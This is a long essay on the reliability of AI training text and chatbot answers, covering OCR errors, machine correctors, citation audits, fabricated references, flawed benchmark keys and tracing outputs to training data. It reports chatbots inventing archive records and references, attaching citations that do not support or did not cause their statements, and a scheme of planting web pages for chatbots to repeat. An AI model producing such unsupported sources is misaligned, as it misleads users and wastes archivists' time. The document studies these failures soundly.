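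Google supplied a quality score for most volumes, and the average was 88.38 out of 100. Cargnelutti and colleagues ran OCRoscope on the same texts and got an average of 88.16. The averages are close, but when the researchers plotted the scores by decade, the two measures differed by about ten points for both the eighteenth and the twentieth centuries, and they could not fully explain why. They acknowledge that the scores are hard to check without the page images. They postponed the general release of those images but offered to share them with researchers and libraries for review.

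To find duplicates, they used Simhash, which reduces each book to a short string of ones and zeros. Every overlapping seven-character sequence in the book contributes a one or a zero to each position in the string, and the more common value is kept, so a few misread letters seldom change the result. Books with the same string were candidate duplicates, but the program rejected those in different languages or with lengths that differed by 15% or more. This left 73,797 volumes with at least one near-duplicate, representing 32,431 distinct texts. If one copy of each text is kept, the other 41,366 volumes, 3.84% of the collection, are likely to be superfluous.

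In a manual check of 100 randomly chosen groups, 97% were correct. The check measured false alarms, but not the duplicates the program missed. Two badly scanned copies of one book might easily get different strings, so the real share of duplicates could be higher. Langlais and colleagues reported negligible duplication in early tests of Common Corpus, because, they say, libraries have little reason to digitise a text twice. Burns and colleagues found many duplicates in its Latin texts. Popular Latin works went through many editions, which different libraries scanned, so both findings may be right for the texts tested.

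Harvard kept the likely duplicates and published a list of them so that users could decide whether to remove them. A philologist would want this, because although a second copy gives a text extra weight in training, it may also preserve a word that the first scan garbled.

The Harvard team treated its own changes in the same way. A small program labeled each line as part of a paragraph, a heading, a page number and so on, and another program used these labels to reassemble the text. The classifier agreed with the test labels only 71% of the time and found about seven million page numbers in some 335 million pages, so it probably missed most of them. But readers can see what changed, because Harvard published the original scanned text beside the processed version. This serves the purpose of Jerome's obelus and asterisk, although readers have to compare the two versions themselves.

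Common Corpus gives the licence and language of each document and, for the vast majority, a web address for the source. To protect people's privacy, its makers replaced phone numbers, email addresses and similar details in the originals with invented but realistic ones. The change is reasonable and the paper discloses it, but a reader who found such a number in the corpus could not tell that it was invented.

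### Correctors that guess

The natural remedy for billions of damaged words is to repair them with a language model, and Pleias built one called OCRonos. Langlais and colleagues describe it as generally faithful, without giving an error rate, and admit that on badly damaged pages it can rewrite the text rather than correct it. In one of their examples, OCRonos changes "through are insurance program" to "through the insurance program". "Our" would make equally good sense, and only the original document can show which is right.

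McCarthy's corrector, Emendator, recovered more than 760,000 damaged samples of Latin. McCarthy warns that it pulls the text towards the Latin it was trained on, "taking editorial liberties where there is ambiguity". In a sentence about a theologian from Lisbon, it turned "/Egidinslufitanusolufiponc" into "Egidius Lusitanus olusipone". The first letter was probably a joined Æ, which the scanner had split into a slash and an E, and the corrector dropped the slash. McCarthy also says that Emendator introduced abbreviations such as "S. Theol. Mag.", where the text given as the original has the full words for "master of sacred theology". But the damaged text already contains "S.Thcol.Mag.", so the abbreviations were probably on the printed page, and the text given as the original is more likely an expanded version.

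The only check McCarthy describes on Emendator's output is that its length had to be between half and one and a half times that of the input. This stops the model from running on indefinitely, but a correction that changed every name and date would still pass.

The same problem affects training text that a model has rewritten from ordinary web pages. To test a rewritten version, someone would have to keep the original page and check that it supports every statement in the new version and that the new version leaves nothing out. Checking that the two are similar in length or topic is not enough. For example, if a page dated Piero's letter 12 February 1461 and explained the Florentine calendar, a summary might keep the date and drop the explanation.

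Newer systems read the photograph of a page directly and use learned patterns of the language to help with unclear words. They make fewer mistakes overall, but *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, warns that relying on likely wording can become a liability on damaged pages. (CER is the character error rate, the usual measure of transcription accuracy.) Where a conventional scanner leaves visible rubbish, these systems can insert fluent words that are not on the page. OCRoscope would give the invented words a better score than the rubbish. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) describes a test that changes some words on a page of Greek to nonsense and checks whether the system copies the nonsense or "repairs" it to real words. Scribes made the same kind of repair, which is why editors learned to trust difficult readings.

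Going back to the photographs can still work very well. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026), in *Stoicheia*, needed ancient Greek to train a model that restores damaged inscriptions. They scanned every Greek page again with a system adapted to Greek accents instead of correcting the Internet Archive's existing text, and this roughly quadrupled the amount they could use. They sorted the result by quality, left about 90 million words untouched, and had a language model repair another 271 million. The model was instructed to correct only well-known scanning errors and to discard what it could not read. They also had a model translate 676,000 passages from Latin into Greek, as Erasmus did for the end of Revelation, but kept these in a separate, labelled set.

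Even a perfect scan of a printed Greek text only reproduces a modern edition. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland point out that ancient copies had no accents and almost no spaces or punctuation. Much of what a model learns from the printed text therefore comes from medieval scribes and modern editors.

### Who is responsible for a billion corrections?

Burns, in *Is Agentic Philology an Oxymoron?*, counts the errors in the Latin of AI training collections in the billions and concludes that people cannot correct them by hand. Small correction models may not be enough either, because there are few sets of damaged and corrected Latin to train them on. Liu, in *Interning in the ISAW Library*, describes helping to make one such set as a summer intern. Burns therefore considers AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over a long period without step-by-step instructions. He acknowledges that taking people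 out of the process does not fit easily with what philologists expect of authority and control, and asks for more debate about it.

Those expectations are partly about the editor's reputation. *The End of Philology?* (Battezzato, 2025) shows that scholars have often presented a conjecture as a glimpse into the mind of an ancient writer, and that a successful one brings its author lasting fame. A machine's conjecture undermines this way of talking. Battezzato also argues that no edition is definitive, since textual choices are always partly subjective, and that AI could greatly help with the many minor texts that still lack a reliable edition.

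There is also a practical reason for wanting an editor in control. When Barbaro changed a word in Pliny, a critic could look at the passage and disagree. If an agent made a billion changes, an editor could check 1,000 of them at random. If 20 were mistakes, the editor could estimate that about 2% of all the changes, or 20 million, were wrong, but would not know which ones. That may be acceptable for training a model, but a reader who wanted to quote Erasmus would still need to check the original page.

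### Vegetative electron microscopy

In 2022 a Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym "Paralabrax clathatus" noticed that a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater claimed to have used "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. The chemist reported it on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published research, and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers. Retraction Watch (2025), a website that follows corrections and withdrawals of scientific papers, reported that Magazinov found the phrase in several other papers, mostly with authors from Iran.

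Magazinov also found a possible source, a 1959 paper printed in two columns. On one page, "vegetative", from a phrase about the cell wall, is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the next column, so a program that read straight across the page would join them into one phrase. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) identifies two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* where digitisation produced the phrase this way.

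The phrase may instead have come from a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a common technique. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used "vegetative electron microscopy" in English captions and abstracts, which Snoswell and colleagues attribute to a translation error. Leoniceno had reasoned in the same way about ivy and rockrose. The publisher MDPI later corrected one paper to "scanning electron microscopy", which fits this explanation, although an editor might have made the same correction whatever caused the mistake.

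Snoswell and colleagues then tested language models by giving them passages from the old papers to continue. GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. A version of GPT-3.5 rated it 2.2 times more likely than the next alternative. The phrase also appeared in the later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. From what developers had disclosed about their training data, the researchers concluded that the models most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages.

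This is good evidence that GPT-3 had learned the phrase from somewhere, and that a misread column can produce it, but it does not show which document the model learned it from. By 2020 GPT-3 could have learned it from the bad scans, the Iranian papers, or both. GPT-3 was also far larger than the models that passed the test, so it might have retained a rare phrase that they would not have, even with the same data. The test also does not show why the phrase appears in later papers. Some writers may have relied on an AI model, but others may have copied an earlier paper or made the same mistake in translation.

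Two unrelated accidents seem to have produced the same strange error. This is a warning for textual critics, who would normally take such a shared error as proof of common descent.

The phrase still appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar in April 2025, after it had been traced. Springer Nature had retracted the wastewater paper. Elsevier at first defended another paper, telling Retraction Watch that the phrase was shorthand for electron microscopy of "vegetative structures". Magazinov pointed out that the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria, and Elsevier later issued a correction. None of this changed the models that had already learned the phrase. Developers could remove every page that contains it before training a new model, but they would also lose the articles explaining that it is nonsense. Such a filter also works only for errors that somebody has already noticed.

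### Pages that change

The corrected papers also show why a web address is a poor record of a source. If a crawler saved MDPI's article before the correction, the training text has "vegetative", but a checker who follows the link today finds "scanning" and might conclude that the crawler or the model made the mistake. Different versions can even be online at the same time. Readers of the Retraction Watch article found a 2020 paper whose abstract had the phrase on the web page but not in the PDF.

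A checker therefore needs the saved copy. Common Crawl publishes numbered snapshots, each with an index. McCarthy used snapshot CC-MAIN-2025-51. For each page, the index gives the saved copy's starting position and length in the archive file, so a program can fetch exactly that copy. If a developer recorded the snapshot and the position, others could repeat the comparison years later. To check the changes the developer made afterwards, they would also need a copy of the training text itself.

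Langlais and colleagues list several collections that were withdrawn after legal complaints, including Books3, a collection of books that developers had used to train many models, and a well-known set of mathematics problems. Researchers could no longer repeat work that had depended on these collections.

### Closed collections and disclosure laws

Most developers of commercial models do not publish their training corpora, though two laws now require developers to disclose some information about their training data. Some scholarly collections are also closed. The licence of the *Thesaurus Linguae Graecae*, the best digital collection of ancient Greek, forbids redistribution, so others cannot fully reproduce models trained on it.

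The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Companies must give the size of the training data in broad ranges, name the largest public datasets, and describe other kinds of data, including text generated by AI. They must also list the top 10% of domains, by amount of content taken, for web pages they collected themselves, with a lower requirement for small companies. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market before then.

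California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of items, and when the developers collected the data. Developers must also disclose whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, whether and why they cleaned or modified the data, and whether they used AI-generated data.

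An outsider can use these summaries to establish that a developer used a particular dataset or a large website. For GPT-3's strange phrase, such a summary could have confirmed that Common Crawl was in the corpus, which OpenAI had already disclosed. It would not have shown whether the page with the misread columns had survived the filters, or how often it appeared. Neither law gives the public a copy of the training text, so outsiders cannot collate it with the originals or search it for phrases a model has produced. A small website may be missing from the European summary even if it was in the corpus. The California law requires developers to disclose that they modified their data, but a sentence saying so does not record what they changed.

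### Treating a dataset as an archive

Several researchers have proposed that developers learn from archivists, who decide what to collect and record those decisions. Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru's *Lessons from Archives* (2020) recommends archival practices on consent, inclusion, power, transparency and privacy, and argues that data collection should be its own specialism within machine learning. Meera Desai and colleagues' *An Archival Perspective on Pretraining Data* (2024) analyses training corpora as informal archives, in which every choice about what to include involves a judgement about value. Burns and colleagues cite both papers to support examining Latin collections this way.

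Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, object to developers who treat training texts as interchangeable, like barrels of oil. They want more detailed information about each book, including its author, genre and date, and how it reached the dataset. They also recommend "data essays", which explain a dataset's history and limitations, and small models trained on collections that specialists have chosen for a particular purpose.

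This would have helped with several of the problems above. A note that a Latin file came from a two-column folio, for instance, would warn users to look for misread columns. But spending even one minute on each of Harvard's 983,004 volumes would take a librarian more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, and one minute is not enough to find out much about a book. Harvard's 242 billion tokens are also less than 2% of the 14 to 36 trillion that Langlais and colleagues give for recent large models with public documentation.

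Careful curation is realistic for a small model of nineteenth-century English or Irish migration records, and Klein and colleagues prefer such models. Developers of the largest models could document whole sources by hand, examine random samples from each, and use programs like OCRoscope to check individual pages. A curator who read the samples still couldn't fully judge their effect, because data that reads as harmless can change a model in ways no reader would expect.

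## Checks of deployed systems: AI statements against the documents they cite

People who use a chatbot can seldom inspect its training text, but many chatbots now search the web and put links beside their answers that anyone can open. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. Researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of these links and report failure rates ranging from under 3% to over 60%. Much of this variation arises because the studies counted different things as failures.

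### From a link to a fact

Suppose a chatbot gives 12 February 1461 as the date of Piero's letter about the lost ship, and links to a web page. A checker opens the link to check whether the page exists and gives that date for the letter. If the page is a family-history forum, whoever wrote it probably copied the date, so the checker traces the copies back to the printed edition or the letter itself. The letter may still be wrong, and the checker could discover that only from the harbour register. The checker may also want to know whether the chatbot got the date from the forum, since it may have produced the date from its training and added a link to a page that happened to match.

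These steps get progressively harder. A program can test a million links overnight, but somebody has to read a page to know what it says, and tracing a repeated claim to its origin can take days. Comparing the answer with the page can't settle the last step, whether the chatbot relied on the page, because both would look the same either way. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article about health information, observes that the links a chatbot displays often show only that a source exists, and sometimes fail to show even that.

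### Records that never existed

In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives historians of war use heavily, was receiving requests for documents it had never had. ICRC's *Important notice* warns that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and whole research platforms. It adds that failing to find a record does not mean the ICRC is hiding it. Scientific American's *Librarians Aren’t Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About* reports the same problem at the Library of Virginia, which estimates that ChatGPT wrote 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Some of these questions cite books or records that do not exist.

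An invented reference costs an archivist more time than a real one. A real record turns up and the search ends. When nothing turns up, the reader may have copied the number incompletely, or another institution may hold the document, and the ICRC's notice mentions both possibilities. The archivist then has to look into the history of the reference itself. (A model can invent references even if every reference in its training text was real.)

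Invented references have also reached published research. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) discusses a count that Topaz and colleagues made for *The Lancet*. They examined 125.6 million references in about 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. Only about one reference in 31,000 was fabricated, but the share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

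The other count, from Zhao and colleagues' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), is about 147,000 invented references in 2025 alone. This is an estimate rather than a list of confirmed cases, and it covers more fields and includes arXiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before any journal has reviewed them. The two totals therefore don't contradict each other, and both studies found a steep rise. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* also found more invented references in papers whose language looked more like AI writing, with a moderate correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields. Papers with one author or a small team had higher rates than those with larger teams, perhaps because fewer people had read the reference list.

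Automatic matching alone would overstate the number of nonexistent references, since a real report may be missing from the databases and a real title may contain a typo. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 464 candidates in the computing education literature. After checking them by hand and giving authors the benefit of the doubt, the researchers confirmed 30, in 14 papers. At SIGCSE, the field's main American conference, the confirmed number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

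AI researchers have the same trouble with their own papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked all the papers from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Ansari of 100 invented references in papers from another conference, NeurIPS 2025. Two-thirds were complete fabrications, and all 100 had several details wrong. A tired author might get a year or an initial wrong but would rarely combine a false title with false authors, so the pattern of errors helps to show where a reference came from, much as it helps editors trace the source of a manuscript's text.

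### What the linked page says

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, and a significant problem with sources in 31%. Gemini had source problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each.

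The 31% includes answers with no links and claims about sources that nobody could verify, so it is not the share of links that misrepresent a page. Gemini was responsible for most of the missing links and unverifiable claims. The journalists had also told the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. They had an interest in the result, since assistants compete with broadcasters for an audience, but they also knew the material well enough to catch small changes. For example, Sharon Graham, the leader of a British trade union, had told the BBC that her members could not afford "savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted her as saying "drastic pay reductions".

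Some links led to pages unrelated to the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called these "ceremonial citations", added to give an impression of research. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing on the subject on GPB's website and wrongly concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. Valla also argued from silence, but his argument was stronger because the historians he relied on would have mentioned the loss of half an empire.

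The assistants were already improving. In the BBC's own set of answers, the share with significant problems had fallen to 37%, from 51% in the study it published in February 2025. All four companies have since replaced the models behind these products, so the figures are a poor guide to the current ones. The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gives the 2025 results.

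The British charity Full Fact has since begun a regular test of a different kind. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its fact checkers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate. The failures included outdated rules and figures presented as current, and rules from one part of the United Kingdom presented as applying to all of it. Some models' answers also changed from one day to the next, which researchers cannot detect if they ask each question only once.

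In 2025 the SourceCheckup study tested whether the sources that chatbots cited supported their medical statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the study found that answers with working links were not always fully supported by those sources, even when the model retrieved documents before answering.

### Another model as the judge

A few dozen journalists can read several thousand answers, but larger studies use a language model to compare each statement with the page it cites. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took 11,200 questions from specialist forums on subjects such as medicine, law and programming, and put them to ten models from five companies. They could evaluate 761,495 citations. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and it classified 30.6% of these citations as distorting the source. In most of the distorted cases, the page did not contain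 the statement. On samples of 200, the model's ratings agreed well with those of three human annotators.

Seo and colleagues could download only 58% of the cited web addresses. They call their failure rates lower bounds because the missing pages were mostly on forums, which they consider less suitable sources. This reasoning makes sense for their measure of suitability but not for distortion, since a chatbot might report a forum post accurately. Some of the pages they downloaded may also have changed since the chatbot's search, or the search program may have given the chatbot text that their crawler did not get. In either case, a statement that came from the source would look invented.

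In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested long research reports instead of short answers. They gave 130 research questions to 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the models from the three big American companies, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the judge found that the cited page supported the statement in only 39% of cases for GPT-5 Mini, the worst of these models, and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best.

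Onweller and colleagues counted strictly. The judge failed a statement if the cited page contradicted it or did not mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. When a link came at the end of a passage, their program also assigned it to every earlier sentence without a link, although writers often mean such a reference to cover only the last sentence. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports another test, in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. That test used different questions and models, so its results don't show that Onweller and colleagues were wrong, but they do show how much such figures depend on the method.

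Onweller and colleagues' most surprising result is less sensitive to these choices, because it compares each model with itself. They varied how many times a model could use its search tools, from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, the share of supported statements fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, while nearly all the links still worked. They suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. Longer searches may also lead to more detailed statements, which are harder to find on a single page.

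### Wikipedia, blogs and satire

When a page supports a statement, it may only be repeating what someone else wrote. In the EBU study, Gemini answered Radio France's question about Musk's salute with a claim it attributed to Wikipedia. The Wikipedia article attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a *Le Monde* article that was behind a paywall, so a reader without a subscription could not find out who had first made the claim. Radio-Canada counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers, and 58% were Wikipedia.

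Seo and colleagues asked specialists which kinds of publication were suitable for which subjects. A personal blog, for example, might do for a cooking question but not a medical one. By this standard, 27.1% of the citations came from unsuitable sources. The models that chose better sources often reported them less accurately. GPT-5 took only 8.0% of its citations from unsuitable sources but distorted 42.3% of all the sources it cited. For Claude Haiku the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. The two measures rank these models in opposite order, so a study that used only one would have misled readers who cared more about the other.

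A source from a suitable type of publisher may not be a primary source, and primary sources can also mislead. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini relied on two pages from the Kremlin and one from a Russian embassy. These pages are primary evidence of the Russian government's position, but they did not mention that Putin could stay in office so long only because of two changes to the constitution.

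### Links chosen after the sentence

A citation can be correct even if the chatbot did not use the cited document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a system that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The document supports the answer, but the model had learned the capital in training and would have given it anyway. They call this post-rationalization. They count a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and helped to cause it.

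This can happen because the number or link usually comes after the sentence it belongs to. By then the sentence is part of the model's input, so the model can pick the document that most resembles it, whether or not the sentence came from that document.

Wallat and colleagues tested this by copying words from a model's answer into a document the model had not cited. If the model then cited that document, it was probably choosing its citation by matching words. They report that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of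 a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

The citation moved to the altered passage in about 14% of cases on two sets of questions, 9% on a third and 3% on a fourth. The control mattered because a raw count can badly mislead. In one version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the model already cited for another sentence. The model then cited that passage somewhere in its answer up to 90% of the time, but it had cited the passage every time before they planted the words. They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, though the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about seven percentage points.

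These percentages don't measure how often a model adds ordinary citations after it has already arrived at an answer. The altered passage contained part of the answer, so there was some reason to cite it. And a model whose citation stayed in place may still have been able to answer before it read anything.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, got closer to the cause with a set of 225 facts that had changed after the models were trained, such as footballers' clubs and company directors. A model that gives the new answer has probably taken it from the search results, although GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, could answer 24 of 103 questions about these facts without searching.

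With its normal web search, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the cases in which it searched. In those cases it answered from the short extracts that search engines show under each result. In August 2026 it had to check the statement that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, which was false because Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none, and confirmed the statement with a link to an old page on PayPal's site.

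Luna got 93.5% of the plain questions right, and the cited page contradicted only 2.6% of its answers. The 2.6% rate is far below the rates Seo and Onweller found because Walters and colleagues counted contradictions but not statements that were missing from the page.

The researchers then gave seven model configurations identical search results. Answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page, and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. The weakest model also skipped opening pages most often, so this comparison alone does not prove that opening them helps. A further experiment on 50 statements about sport gives better evidence. The model gemma-4-31b accepted the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the page itself, and never when the researchers put the page in its input. The small model qwen3-8b improved less, from 16 errors to 8 in 49 cases.

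To understand the remaining errors, Walters and colleagues examined the models' internal calculations, which pass through a series of stages called layers. In qwen3-8b, the footballer's new club ranked above the old one in some of the later layers, but the old club ranked higher just before the answer. The page had affected the calculation without determining the result, so whether a model "used" a page is partly a matter of degree.

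### An exam with disputed answers

Developers judge models by tests, and a test's answer key is also a set of claims that people can check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced an exam of very hard questions contributed by experts in many subjects. A community programme collected reports of errors until 21 March 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. The organisers replaced the flagged questions and finalised a set of 2,500 on 3 April.

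Later that year FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, compared the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research. Using its own software and human experts, it found that peer-reviewed papers directly conflicted with 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* explains that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

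The way the organisers chose questions made this worse. They wanted questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that test. One disputed question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all matter. The official answer was oganesson. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus's comment on the FutureHouse findings, quotes this as an example of a trick question. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, an artificial element, and chemists predict that it would be a solid at room temperature.

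A conflict with a published paper does not prove that an answer is wrong, because the paper may be mistaken. The exam's makers responded in a later version of their paper by reporting how often experts disagreed with the answers. On a set of health-related questions, the rate was 18%, or 25% under a method closer to FutureHouse's. So the two sides disagreed more about the size of the problem than about whether it existed. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

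If all the disputed answers were wrong, a model that answered all of these questions correctly would score only about 71%. A model that scored higher would have to be repeating some of the errors in the answer key. However, the audit covered a fairly small part of the exam. About 41% of the exam's questions are in mathematics, where a checker would work through the problem rather than look up the answer in a journal.

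### Pages written for chatbots to find

A chatbot can also accurately report a page that was written to deceive. Annius of Viterbo forged works by ancient historians for scholars who trusted old books, and people can now put up websites in the hope that chatbots will find and repeat them. This should work best for claims that nobody reliable has written about. A few planted pages will make little difference to the search results for an event that a hundred newspapers have covered, but they may be the only pages that mention an event that never happened.

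The EBU study found that ChatGPT and Copilot both cited prvnizpravy.cz when Czech Radio asked them why President Zelensky does not wear suits. Czech military intelligence had identified the site as a source of Russian disinformation, although the study does not report that either answer contained a falsehood.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, has tried to measure how false claims in the news affect chatbots. The EBU study summarises its results for August 2024 and August 2025. Over that year chatbots began to search the web, and the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The share of answers with false information nearly doubled. Going from 69 answers per 100 questions to 100 would produce only 45% more false answers if the added answers were wrong as often as the others. Either the questions that chatbots used to decline were unusually difficult,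 or searching had exposed them to bad sources.

A year later the results were much better. In August 2026 NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread (Abu-Fadel 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the false assumption. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo 2026) adds that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

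Full Fact (2026) found more failures that same month. Several models repeated false claims circulating online, some even after Full Fact published corrections. A lack of reliable pages cannot explain those cases. NPR's questions concerned government propaganda, which many journalists investigate, whereas Full Fact also asked about faked pictures and royal quarrels.

None of these tests isolates the effect of planting a website, because the false stories also circulated on social media and in ordinary news. To measure it, researchers could publish a harmless invented claim on a few new sites, then ask chatbots for several weeks about both that claim and a similar one they had not published anywhere. Walters and colleagues point out that if chatbots answer without opening pages, someone planting a false claim only has to get a misleading sentence into the extract that the search engine displays.

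### Theorems without a source

All these checks compare a claim with something that already exists. A new mathematical theorem has no earlier document that could confirm it, and if someone found one, the theorem would not be new. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough values of s is the sum

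ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½.

According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities around Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, the proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read comfortably. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each step must follow from the axioms or from results already proved. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even starts from a = 2m and b = 2n and must supply a whole number k for which a + b = 2k. The number is m + n, and a small program called the kernel checks that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n) by the rules of arithmetic. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.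 The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an outside mathematician's computer checks also confirmed it.

This check does not depend on who wrote the proof or which texts the model learned from. People still have to compare the formal statement with the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, since a perfect proof of a slightly different statement would be useless. But the statement is only a few lines long, and anyone with the right training can read it beside a textbook. People also need to confirm that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, and Lean can list the axioms a result depends on.

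Lean's kernel can check few claims outside mathematics. Someone could write the rules of the Florentine calendar in Lean and prove that Piero's February 1461 fell in 1462 by modern reckoning. They would still have to read the harbour register to learn that he had put a false date on his letter.

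## Matching a model's output to its training text

When a chatbot searches the web, a user can open the pages it cites, but what the model learned in training comes without links. If the developer has published the training corpus, a program can use output matching, which means searching the corpus for passages that occur word for word in the model's output. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, released a tool that does this in seconds for its OLMo models, whose training text is public. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool works.

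The training text of one of these models, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the sample answers from the last stage of training. An answer of 458 tokens, the average length in Ai2's speed test, has 105,111 stretches of text that might occur in the corpus. Searching the whole corpus for each one would take far too long, so Ai2 sorted the corpus in advance.

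### A sorted list of positions

Suppose the whole corpus is the sentence "the ship left Pisa and the ship sank". Number the eight words, take the text that runs from each word to the end, and put these eight pieces in alphabetical order:

| Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 5 | and the ship sank |
| 3 | left Pisa and the ship sank |
| 4 | Pisa and the ship sank |
| 8 | sank |
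| 2 | ship left Pisa and the ship sank |
| 7 | ship sank |
| 1 | the ship left Pisa and the ship sank |
| 6 | the ship sank |

The index stores only the numbers on the left, because the program can look up the words in the corpus. Computer scientists call such an index a suffix array. It puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. "The ship" begins the last two rows, so it occurs twice, at words 1 and 6.

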